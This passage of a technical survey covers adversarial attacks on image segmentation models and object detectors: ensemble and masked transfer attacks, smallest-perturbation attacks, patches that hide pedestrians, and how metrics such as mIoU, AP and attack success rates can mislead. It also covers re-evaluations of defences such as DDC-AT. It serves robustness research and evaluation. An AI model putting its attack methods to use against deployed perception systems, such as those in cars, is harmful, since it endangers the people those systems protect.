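An attacker can compute a substitute model's exact gradients without querying the victim, but they may differ from the victim's gradients. Noise that fools several substitutes is more likely to fool the victim too. The attacker therefore minimises a weighted sum of the substitutes' losses, $\sum_i \alpha_i L_i$, where $L_i$ measures how far substitute $i$'s output is from the wrong output the attacker wants.

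Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that the weights matter a great deal for detectors, because different detectors have very different training losses. In their targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an unweighted sum mostly attacked YOLOv3. They balance the $N$ substitutes with

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_j L_j}{N L_i}$$

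If two models have losses of 60 and 1, their weights are 0.51 and 30.5, and both weighted losses equal 30.5. This weighting equalises the losses but not the gradients that PGD follows, so one model may still dominate the attack.

The attack then adjusts the weights to suit the victim. It raises or lowers one weight, recomputes the noise on the substitutes, submits the image, and keeps the weight that gives the lowest loss on the victim. A few queries are enough because the attack searches over a handful of weights instead of 1.6 million colour values.

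For detectors, the goal was to make a chosen wrong label appear on an object. Cai and colleagues used two substitutes, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, on 500 PASCAL VOC images with a budget of 10/255. The table gives the success rate in percent, with five queries where they tuned the weights:

| Weights | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
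| balanced | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| tuned on the victim | 24.3 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.0 | 15.4 |
| balanced and tuned | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |

DETR was the hardest victim, but with five substitutes the success rate rose to 53.2%.

For segmentation, balancing the substitute models' losses matters less because they all use cross-entropy. With six substitutes and a perturbation budget of 8/255, untargeted noise reduced a PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to 3.62% without any queries and to 0.90% after 20 queries.

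Noise computed only on detectors hardly affected a segmentation model in targeted attacks, and noise from segmentation models hardly affected a detector. When Cai and colleagues put both kinds of model into the ensemble, a single perturbation of 10/255 reached success rates of 60–70% on RetinaNet and PSPNet.

### SegTrans: hiding most of the image

Running several substitutes takes a lot of computation. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a single substitute and varies the image instead. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a small random rectangle in each cell, and blacks out the rest. In each iteration, the attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy summed over five such copies, $\sum_j L\big(f((x+\delta) \odot m_j),\, y\big)$, where the mask $m_j$ is 1 inside the rectangles of copy $j$ and 0 elsewhere.

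The masks stop the substitute from using the surroundings to correct its predictions. They also change which features are available in each copy, so the noise can't depend on a fixed set that only the substitute uses.

Song and colleagues tested their SegTrans attack by computing noise on an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone and applying it to a DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, using a budget of 8/255. On PASCAL VOC, SegTrans lowered mIoU from 75.6% to 13.0%, while PGD lowered it to 37.7% and the ensemble attack of Cai and colleagues lowered it to 25.7%. Over 12 combinations of models and datasets, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.5 points more than the ensemble attack. It processed about twice as many images per second as the ensemble attack, but about a fifth fewer than PGD.

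The comparison isn't quite equal, because SegTrans changed the images much more. All three attacks were allowed a change of 8 colour levels, but the paper's image-quality figures imply a root mean square change of about 7.5 for SegTrans and 3.3 for both PGD and the ensemble. Some of SegTrans's advantage may come from stronger noise rather than from the masks.

### Why a shared backbone helps

Song and colleagues also swapped the backbones. The table shows the mIoU left on PASCAL VOC when the substitute is always an FCN:

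| Victim | Clean | Noise from MobileNet | Noise from ResNet-50 | Noise from ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, MobileNet | 70.6 | 0.9 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 71.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 75.6 | 40.6 | 13.0 | 2.1 |

The attack is strongest when the backbones match, even though the rest of the model differs. The early DAG experiments and the transfer tests on DETR models pointed the same way. The chain rule suggests why. If the backbone $B$ turns the image into features $z = B(x)$, the gradient is

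$$\nabla_x L = J_B(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L$$

where $J_B$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the colour values. Two models with the same backbone and similar weights have nearly the same $J_B$, so the same image changes have a large effect on the features of both. Their later layers then receive similarly damaged features.

Using a different backbone can weaken a transferred attack, but it is not a reliable defence. Cai and colleagues computed PGD noise on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. The noise lowered a DeepLabV3 with the same backbone to 5.05% mIoU, but a DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 only to 25.74%. Their ensemble of six substitute models, all with ResNet-50, lowered the ResNet-101 model to 4.84% without any queries.

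A shared backbone design doesn't guarantee transfer either. Liang and colleagues used three white-box methods to attack a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and each cut its mAP to 5% or less. The same noise only lowered the mAP of FCOS, which also uses ResNet-50, from 54% to between 42% and 51%, possibly because the two backbones had quite different weights. PRFA's noise was weaker on Faster R-CNN, leaving it at 21%, but it reduced FCOS to 27%. PRFA never used Faster R-CNN's gradients, so its coarse squares may have been less closely fitted to that detector.

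## How is attack success measured, and what do the numbers hide?

A model's score under attack depends on both the attack and the rule for counting errors. The same attacks can rank differently under different rules, and some rules count an object as lost even when the detector still finds it.

### Pixel accuracy and mIoU can disagree

Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 person pixels, and the model labels all of them correctly. One attack turns 20 road pixels into "person", and another turns all 10 person pixels into "road":

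| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Person IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 road pixels become "person" | 80% | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 10 person pixels become "road" | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first attack is stronger by accuracy and the second by mIoU. The two metrics also differ in how they compare real attacks. On their robust PASCAL VOC model, with a budget of 8/255, Croce and colleagues found that the sigmoid version of CosPGD and the class-balanced masked loss left almost the same pixel accuracy, 77.8% and 77.4%. The mIoU was 47.3% after CosPGD and 38.4% after the attack with the masked loss.

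Rony and colleagues don't use mIoU to judge attacks because it favours small regions and doesn't show how close an attack came to fooling every pixel. Pixel accuracy, by contrast, favours large regions. In the example above, erasing the only person in the scene lowers pixel accuracy by just ten points, and in a real street scene the drop would usually be smaller. Reporting both scores avoids the problem.

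Both scores also depend on whether the evaluator counts background pixels. On ADE20K, evaluators usually skip pixels outside the 150 labelled classes. Croce and colleagues object that an attacker can't restrict the damage to pixels in those classes, so a model has to be robust everywhere. If the evaluator skips the background, an attack can make the model label it as people without lowering the model's score.

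Leaving background pixels out of the evaluation can raise a model's scores on clean images. An ordinary UPerNet trained to recognise background as an extra class scored 80.2% in accuracy and 43.8% in mIoU without those pixels, but 75.5% and 41.1% with them. Learning the extra class barely changed its scores on the labelled classes, where a model trained without it scored 80.4% and 43.8%. The size and direction of the effect depend on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, background is often the easiest class, so leaving it out could lower a model's clean accuracy. The evaluator would still miss any false objects that an attack creates in the background.

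### SEA: the worst of three attacks

No single loss is best for every image, so Croce and colleagues combine three in an ensemble called SEA. It runs a separate 300-iteration APGD attack with the shrinking budget for each loss (masked cross-entropy, class-balanced masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence) and keeps the most damaging results.

For pixel accuracy, SEA can choose the most damaging attack for each image independently. If the three attacks leave 60%, 55% and 70% of an image's pixels correct, SEA keeps the 55% result.

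For mIoU it does, because the benchmark pools the pixel counts. Take an image with 100 bicycle pixels. Attack A leaves 20 of them correct and creates no false bicycle pixels, while attack B leaves 40 correct and creates 150 false ones. The better choice depends on the other images:

| Bicycle pixels in the other images | Pooled IoU with A | Pooled IoU with B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 correct, union of 900 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
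| 80 correct, union of 900 | 0.100 | 0.104 |

B does more damage if the model still finds most bicycles elsewhere, and A does slightly more if it doesn't. The PASCAL VOC validation set has 1,449 images, so three attacks give $3^{1449}$ combinations, or about $10^{691}$. SEA therefore uses a greedy search:

1. Find the attack with the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, and start with its result for every image.
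2. Shuffle the images. For each one in turn, check whether the result of another attack would lower the test-set mIoU, and switch if it would.
3. Repeat the second step until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes only five to ten rounds. Each check takes little compute because it only replaces one image's pixel counts in the totals, without running the model again. The search may stop at a combination that no single switch can improve, even when changing two images together would lower mIoU further.

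On the robust VOC model, SEA compares with the best of its three attacks as follows:

| Budget | Best single accuracy | SEA accuracy | Best single mIoU | SEA mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 8/255 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| 12/255 | 31.5 | 28.1 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

Much of SEA's advantage in lowering mIoU comes from its search over images. At 8/255, masked cross-entropy alone left an mIoU of 40.6% and the Jensen-Shannon loss 41.3%. Choosing greedily between their results for each image lowered it to 35.2%, below the 38.4% left by the balanced loss, which Croce and colleagues designed to attack mIoU. A real attacker rarely controls a whole test set, so SEA's mIoU reflects an unusual degree of coordination across images.

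SEA also uses 900 iterations in total, while SegPGD and CosPGD used 300 in the same comparison. The extra computation probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because raising each of SEA's attacks from 300 to 500 iterations lowered its scores by only about 0.1 points.

Halmosi and Jelasity avoid the search by scoring each image separately. They keep the lowest score any attack achieved on each image and average these minimums over the test set. This average differs from the usual pooled mIoU, so it isn't directly comparable with SEA's result.

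### The smallest perturbation that works

SEA fixes the budget and measures the damage. Rony and colleagues fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. If $\hat y_a$ is the predicted label of pixel $a$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y_a(x+\delta) \neq y_a \ \text{for every pixel } a, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]$$

A full-size Cityscapes image has over two million pixels, and each one adds a constraint. A predicted label changes in jumps, so their attack, ALMA prox, replaces each constraint with a ratio of logits:

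$$r_a = \frac{u_y - \max_{k \neq y} u_k}{u_{(1)} - u_{(3)}}$$

Here $u_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $u_{(1)}$ and $u_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A road pixel with a logit of 4 for road and 2 and 1 for the other classes has a ratio of 0.67. If an attack moves these logits to 3, 3.1 and 1, the ratio becomes −0.05. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the ratio, so an overconfident model doesn't look harder to fool.

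ALMA prox gives each pixel a penalty weight, which it raises while the attack fails on that pixel and lowers once it succeeds. The weight depends on the pixel's current prediction, as in SegPGD and CosPGD, but also on its history, so a pixel on which the attack has failed for many iterations counts more.

Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful once 99% of the pixels are misclassified, because the last few might require a much larger perturbation. Their attack starts with all the constraints and gradually drops the hardest 1% by the last iteration.

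It also has to shrink the perturbation. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ depends only on the largest change, so following its gradient would reduce one colour value and leave the rest alone. ALMA prox instead follows each gradient step on the penalties with a proximal step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \arg\min_{v}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|v-\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|v\|_\infty$$

The first term keeps the new perturbation close to the old one, and the second lowers its largest entry. The solution clips all the entries to a common limit. If we ignore the valid colour range, the amounts clipped off add up to $\lambda$. For example, if three colour values have changed by 5, 4 and 1 levels and $\lambda$ is 3, the new limit is 3, which takes 2 levels off the first change and 1 off the second. Alternating between the two kinds of step is called proximal splitting. ALMA prox does this for 500 iterations, without a budget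 set in advance.

The size of the perturbation depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Rony and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which count as successful if 99% of the pixels match a chosen map. On PASCAL VOC, the map was all background. On Cityscapes, it was a smoothed map of the most common label at each position. The table gives the median perturbation in colour levels for a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone. FMN is another smallest-perturbation attack, adapted from image classification:

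| Attack | VOC, untargeted | VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 0.37 | 255 | 3.49 |
| DAG | 5.69 | 4.21 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
| FMN | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.97 | 255 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

The smallest PGD perturbation was found with a binary search that tried 13 budgets, running PGD for 40 steps at each. On VOC, PGD needed a perturbation over 200 times larger for the untargeted goal than for the targeted one. Most VOC pixels already belong to the target class, background, so the targeted attack starts close to its goal. Cross-entropy also suits targeted attacks better, because its gradient is largest for the pixels furthest from the target, whereas in untargeted attacks it is largest for pixels already fooled.

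Rony and colleagues record each failed attack as the largest possible change, 255, so a median of 255 means that the attack failed on at least half the images. This makes averages hard to interpret. FMN's untargeted attack on Cityscapes failed on about 35% of the images, and those failures account for almost all of its mean of 96.57 but don't show in its median of 1.97. Rony and colleagues therefore also plot the share of images on which an attack has not yet succeeded at each perturbation size.

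### A fixed budget or a fixed amount of damage

Even when read at a single budget, such as 8/255, that plot measures something different from pixel accuracy. If an attack fools 98% of the pixels in every image, pixel accuracy is 2%, but the attack has failed on every image by the 99% rule. If another attack fools all the pixels in half the images and none in the rest, pixel accuracy and the attack's success rate are both 50%.

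Halmosi and Jelasity record how many pixels were wrong in each attacked image. This makes the threshold less important, because they can draw the same kind of plot for 90% or any other level of damage.

The smallest perturbations can show that a model is fragile. ALMA prox fooled the DeepLabV3+ model on every Cityscapes validation image with a change of at most 0.55/255, reducing its mIoU to 2.1%. Earlier tests with weaker attacks reported scores of around 50% for other models, with perturbations nearly twice as large. But ALMA prox is less reliable on robust models, as the earlier comparison with APGD showed.

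The smallest perturbations also can't be saved in an ordinary 8-bit image file, because saving rounds any change of less than half a level to zero. Most of the untargeted perturbations in the Cityscapes test, which had a median of 0.24 levels, would disappear. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces valid 8-bit images. Their results apply to a model that receives unrounded pixel values, and an attacker who has to submit a file would need a somewhat larger change.

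### Different failures with the same AP

Detection scores can also hide what an attack has done. In the earlier AP example, a detector finds two objects with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and reports one false box at 0.8, for an AP of 0.83. Suppose the detector belongs to a system that ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5. Various attacks would have these effects:

| Change caused by the attack | AP | Objects the system still sees |
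|---|---|---|
| none | 0.83 | 2 |
| adds a false box at 0.95 | 0.50 | 2 |
| adds a false box at 0.1 | 0.83 | 2 |
| removes the correct box at 0.6 | 0.50 | 1 |
| divides every confidence by ten | 0.83 | 0 |

With a confidence of 0.95, the false box ranks above both correct boxes. Precision is then 1/2 when the detector finds the first object and 2/4 when it finds the second, so AP is 0.50. With a confidence of 0.1, the false box ranks last and does not change AP. An attack that makes the detector miss one of the two objects also gives an AP of 0.50, although the consequences in a car or a surveillance system would be very different.

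Dividing all the confidences by ten leaves their order unchanged, so AP stays the same as long as the evaluator keeps low-confidence boxes. AP covers all possible confidence thresholds, but a system in use has to pick one, and with any threshold above 0.1 it will no longer detect anything.

### When one box becomes several

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that mAP overstates the danger that patches pose to pedestrians. In their examples, a patch cuts mAP almost to zero even though the detector still marks every person with at least one box.

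A patch can lower mAP without making an object disappear, for example by splitting one box into several. If a detector covers a standing person with three equal boxes, one above another, each has an IoU of 1/3 with the true outline. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the evaluator counts three false boxes and a missed person. A single box around the upper body can also fall below the threshold. *BadDet+* (2026), which studies detectors secretly trained to react to a trigger, calls mAP a poor measure of disappearance because duplicate boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes also lower it.

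The attack success rate (ASR) ignores extra boxes. Cao and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP'}$$

where $TP$ is the number of objects that the detector still finds and $TP'$ is the total number of objects. It still uses the 0.5 threshold, so the person covered by three boxes counts as missed.

The practical attack success rate (PASR), proposed as a stricter measure, is the share of images in which the attack hides at least one person. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all. PASR excludes images in which the detector found no one before the attack.

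The measures can disagree about which patch is stronger. Cao and colleagues tested two patches on YOLOv3 that they had made with the same earlier method, T-SEA, but on different detectors. All values are in percent:

| Patch made on | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 28.3 | 52.5 | 36.0 |

The YOLOv4 patch is stronger by mAP but hides fewer people by both other measures. ASR uses the same overlap threshold as mAP, so false boxes and changes in ranking probably explain why mAP orders the patches differently.

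PASR has its own distortions. If each of ten images shows two people and a patch hides one person per image, ASR is 50% and PASR is 100%. In a crowd, however, a hidden person may count as found because a box around someone else overlaps them slightly. Cao and colleagues also did not test their assumption that a car would still brake for a partial box. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, a box around only the upper body could make the person seem further away.

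They also designed a loss to match their measure. For each box, it multiplies the objectness, the "person" score and the IoU with the largest person in the image, and the attack lowers the highest product. Lowering IoU alone had failed because IoU fell only to about 0.6 and the detector still found the person. With YOLOv3 as both source and target, the new method raised PASR only from 58.4% to 60.4%, although mAP fell from 35.1% to 22.3%. Part of this change may come from the method's other new step, which pads some training images so people look smaller.

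### Counting missed and invented objects

mAP combines missed objects and false detections, which two simpler metrics measure separately. The false negative rate is the share of true objects that the detector misses, $FN/(FN+TP)$. It equals the ASR above if both use the same set of true objects. The number of false positives per image is the total number of false boxes divided by the number of images. Nguyen and colleagues also list a false positive rate, but it requires the number of true negatives, and there is no natural way to count all the places where a detector correctly reports nothing.

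Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, report these numbers alongside mAP for patches that disrupt ship detection in radar images. They tested a YOLOv5 detector on 100 images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 for mAP:

| Patch | mAP | False negative rate | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.9 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
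| DPatch | 90.4 | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | 92.2 | 0.087 | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0 | 0.304 | 0.668 |
| their own | 37.2 | 0.413 | 1.021 |

Their own patch lowered mAP by about 61 points, but the detector still found 59% of the ships. It also reported about one false ship per image. DPatch lowered mAP more than RobustDPatch did, but RobustDPatch caused more misses and more false alarms. These differences are small for a test of 100 images, but the measures can disagree because misses and false alarms are counted at a fixed confidence threshold, while mAP depends on how the detections are ranked.

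### What counts as success

"Attack success rate" has no fixed meaning in detection. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses two definitions to test a defence against patches. A patch meant to create a false object succeeds if the detector draws a wrong box with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. A patch meant to hide a person succeeds if no box has both a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with that person.

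The second rule is generous to the attacker. Suppose the attacked detector leaves one box on a person. The rules would judge the attack as follows:

| Remaining box | Usual rule, IoU of 0.5 | Ma and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| confidence 0.85, IoU 0.6 | failure | success | failure |
| confidence 0.95, IoU 0.4 | success | success | failure |

Ma and colleagues report that their printed patch succeeded in 80–100% of tests against an undefended YOLOv3 and 36–43% against Faster R-CNN. These rates would be easier to interpret alongside the share of people without a patch whom the detectors also score below 0.9.

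A high mAP has opposite meanings for the two attacks that Ma and colleagues test. When the attack hides people, it means that the defence works. When the attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, they treat the patch as the correct object, so a high mAP means that the attack works. Without a defence, the success rate for these invented objects was 42.4% when any class counted and 8.2% when the detector had to report the attacker's chosen class.

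For attacks that change a label, *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) counts a success when the detector reports a box of the attacker's class in the original object's place. An attack meant to make a dog look like a horse therefore succeeds even if the detector reports both animals there. *BadDet+* criticises success rates that don't account for such cases.

Other measures count whole images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a fooling ratio that counts an image only if the attack suppresses every box in it. They also describe a "blind degree", the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object. They conclude that published results don't allow a fair comparison of attacks, because papers also differ in their detectors, datasets and query limits.

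A patch can also hide an object just by covering it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) controls for this in tests of vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can output boxes. It counts a failure only if the model still finds the object when a plain grey patch is in the same position. It then sorts the failures into three kinds: no valid box, a box around the patch, and a box somewhere else.

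This control matters most for weak models. On street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, the model InternVL3-2B located only 27.6% of the pedestrians without a patch. Counting every miss as a success would have given the attack a success rate of about 72% even if the patch had no effect. But the control also means that each model's rate covers a different set of images, so the rates don't reliably rank the models.

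### Why a robust score is an upper bound

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can run through the model to confirm the error. A failed attack shows only that one search didn't find such an image. The true worst-case accuracy is the lowest over all allowed perturbations, and an attack tries only a few of them:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the strongest attack tried}$$

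The mIoU or mAP measured under an attack is an upper bound on the model's score under the strongest possible attack. Similarly, the smallest perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest one that exists. Adding another attack to an ensemble can lower these bounds but never raise them, provided the tester keeps the worst result.

Even a weak attack can therefore be worth including in an evaluation. Halmosi and Jelasity found that DAG, which usually needs large perturbations, reached 99% pixel error on some models where ALMA prox failed on many images. SEA's result also falls short of the true worst case. On the robust VOC model at 4/255, SegPGD alone lowered mIoU to 64.8%, slightly below SEA's 64.9%.

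Unlike AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for image classifiers, SEA has no black-box attack to catch models with masked gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA can therefore overestimate the robustness of such models. As a partial check, they computed noise on a less robust Segmenter and applied it to their robust one. At 8/255, this left 63.1% of pixels correct on ADE20K, compared with 33.3% under SEA. If the transferred noise had done more damage than SEA, that would have been a sign of masking.

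Upper bounds are also a poor basis for ranking models. A model that keeps 30% under an attack may still be worse than one that keeps 20%, because a stronger attack could reduce the first to 1% and the second only to 18%. Halmosi and Jelasity saw such a reversal between two adversarially trained models when they moved from a short PGD attack to a stronger set of attacks.

Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, and the bound holds only under the proof's assumptions. ObjectSeeker, a defence for object detectors with such a proof, assumes that each image contains at most one patch. Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in their test images, so images with several people violated this assumption. Averaged over three attacks on Faster R-CNN and DETR, mAP was about 50% with ObjectSeeker and 70% with no defence.

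## What have stronger attacks shown about models thought to be robust?

Several segmentation models and detectors passed their designers' robustness tests but failed when other researchers attacked them with more steps, smaller steps or a different loss. Some later models have withstood these stronger attacks much better. Both groups used adversarial training, so the difference lies in how the training was done.

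### The fall of DDC-AT

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) was an early attempt at adversarial training for segmentation. Its method, DDC-AT, adds extra branches to the network during training and treats pixels differently depending on how a perturbation affects them. Half of the training images were clean, and a three-step attack perturbed the other half. The backbone started as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Xu and colleagues reported good results on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes under both white-box and black-box attacks.

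Gu and colleagues took the released models and attacked them for longer. The table gives the mIoU of three PSPNets on PASCAL VOC, with PGD limited to 8/255. DeepFool is an older attack designed for image classifiers:

| Attack | Ordinary training | DDC-AT | Plain adversarial training, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.64 | 75.89 | 74.51 |
| DeepFool | 14.2 | 67.76 | 55.46 |
| PGD, 10 iterations | 5.21 | 28.46 | 20.04 |
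| PGD, 20 iterations | 4.09 | 19.03 | 17.34 |
| PGD, 40 iterations | 3.64 | 14.30 | 15.84 |
| PGD, 100 iterations | 3.37 | 10.51 | 13.89 |

Testing with DeepFool alone would have overstated DDC-AT's robustness, because that attack lowered its score by only eight points. Under PGD, the score kept falling, and somewhere between 20 and 40 iterations it dropped below that of plain adversarial training. On Cityscapes, however, DDC-AT scored 12.97% after 100 iterations, compared with 3.95% for plain adversarial training.

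SEA, the ensemble of three attacks by Croce and colleagues, removed DDC-AT's remaining robustness. On PASCAL VOC, a budget of 2/255 left 0.2% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 0.1%, and at 8/255 both scores were zero. Croce and colleagues write that SegPGD still indicates robustness at 2/255, but this overstates DDC-AT's robustness. 300 iterations of SegPGD left just 3.9% of pixels correct, so a long run of an existing attack would have been enough to reject the defence.

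DDC-AT does give some protection against extremely small perturbations. Matyasko and colleagues tested it below 2/255 with six attacks, and the most damaging one left these percentages of VOC pixels correct:

| Budget | Ordinary PSPNet | DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 32.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 4.2 | 27.7 |
| 1/255 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

DDC-AT withstands roughly twice the perturbation that an ordinary model does, but it still misclassifies nearly every pixel under a perturbation of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

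### Weak attacks in training and in testing

According to Gu and colleagues, the original evaluation used settings similar to those for image classifiers, with too few steps for segmentation.

The training had the same weakness. Gu and colleagues, who adopted this training setup, used three attack steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.03. A colour value that starts at its original level can reach the edge of that budget only if all three steps push it in the same direction. The network therefore learned to resist attacks that were stopped early, and a test with few attack steps then confirmed that it could.

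### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues found a training method, PIR-AT, that works much better. The backbone starts as a classifier adversarially trained on ImageNet instead of an ordinary one. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a label map, starts from random weights. They then train the whole network only on attacked images, which they generate using PGD with cross-entropy and a budget of 4/255.

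The table shows the effect on a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the scores are the percentages of VOC pixels still correct under SEA:

| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
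| ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

When a segmentation model is adversarially trained for 50 epochs with two attack steps, it becomes robust only if it starts from a robust backbone. Under perturbations of size 4/255, it classifies 86.7% of pixels correctly with a robust starting backbone and 2.6% with an ordinary one. The same short training makes an ImageNet classifier robust, so adversarial training is harder for segmentation.

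After 300 epochs with five attack steps, however, the ordinary start matches the robust start in accuracy at 8/255 and is slightly ahead in mIoU, at 35.1% against 34.6%. On this dataset, the robust backbone mainly saves training time. An attack with $k$ steps multiplies the computation for training by about $k+1$, so 300 epochs with five steps take as much computation as 1,800 ordinary epochs, and 50 such epochs take as much as 300 ordinary ones. These figures leave out the computation needed to make the backbone robust, but anyone can download robust classifiers.

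The closest comparison with DDC-AT uses a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. Under attack at 8/255, the network trained with PIR-AT still classified 50.6% of pixels correctly and had an mIoU of 11.2%, while the one trained with DDC-AT scored zero on both. PIR-AT also used five attack steps instead of three and no clean images in training, so the backbone doesn't explain the whole difference. But the PIR-AT network's clean mIoU was 68.9%, seven points below DDC-AT's.

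Robustness remains much harder to achieve on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Under attack at 8/255, a UPerNet trained with PIR-AT still classified 26.4% of pixels correctly, but its mIoU was only 4.9%. Its clean mIoU was 31.7%, compared with 41.1% after ordinary training.

The VOC result has held up against newer attacks so far. Matyasko and colleagues combined several settings of their Tsallis loss and left 71.2% of pixels correct at 8/255, half a point below SEA's 71.7%, but their mIoU of 36.3% was higher than SEA's. Because a new family of losses gained so little, the earlier attacks were probably close to the limit of this kind of search. However, both teams used APGD with a shrinking budget, so their attacks could miss the same weaknesses.

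### Why the best attack losses did not help in training

Stronger attacks exposed the weak models, but Croce and colleagues gained nothing by using their attack losses in adversarial training. The reason is that adversarial training solves two problems at once:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation perturbs the image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights $\theta$. Losses that leave out misclassified pixels suit the attack but not the weight update, which has to correct those pixels.

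Suppose an attacked pixel has a true-class probability of 0.0001. With two classes, its cross-entropy gradient has a size of 1.41 and its Jensen-Shannon gradient has a size of 0.00065, so the network would learn about 2,000 times less from this error with the Jensen-Shannon loss. Masked cross-entropy would give it no gradient.

That explains why the losses are bad for updating weights, but the attack and the update don't have to use the same loss. Gu and colleagues attacked with SegPGD and updated the weights with ordinary cross-entropy. On Cityscapes, with three attack steps in training, this raised a PSPNet's mIoU from 3.95% to 13.04% under 100 iterations of PGD. With seven steps it made almost no difference (22.80% against 23.13%). On VOC, the gain was at most 2.3 points.

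Increasing the number of steps from three to seven helped more, adding 3 to 19 points across the same models. Gu and colleagues did not release these models, so nobody else has been able to run SEA on them.

### The same mistake in detectors

Adversarially trained detectors had also been tested with weak attacks. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that earlier tests had used FGSM, or PGD with a step as large as the whole perturbation budget. They ran 20 steps of PGD with a step size of a quarter of the budget, and attacked the class loss, the box loss, or both together with weights that account for how common each class is.

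The worst failure was the detector from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, an SSD with a component that tries to recognise attacked images. The paper reported an AP of 41.5% on PASCAL VOC under the class-loss attack, at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 8/255. Li and colleagues used the released code and weights, changed only the step size, and got 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% for an ordinary SSD. They explain that the component reacts only to large perturbations, so an attack can get past it with several small updates.

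This detector's clean score might have raised suspicion, because it had lost less than a point of AP compared with an ordinary SSD, while the adversarially trained SSDs that kept some robustness had lost more than 20. DDC-AT had also lost less than a point. Such a small loss is a good reason to run a longer attack, though it doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, since the robust UPerNet lost only about two points of clean mIoU on VOC.

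Li and colleagues also tried robust backbones. They began with an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, trained the detector on attacked images, and set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the normal value. These are the results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on PASCAL VOC, as AP in percent with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | Both, class-weighted |
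|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

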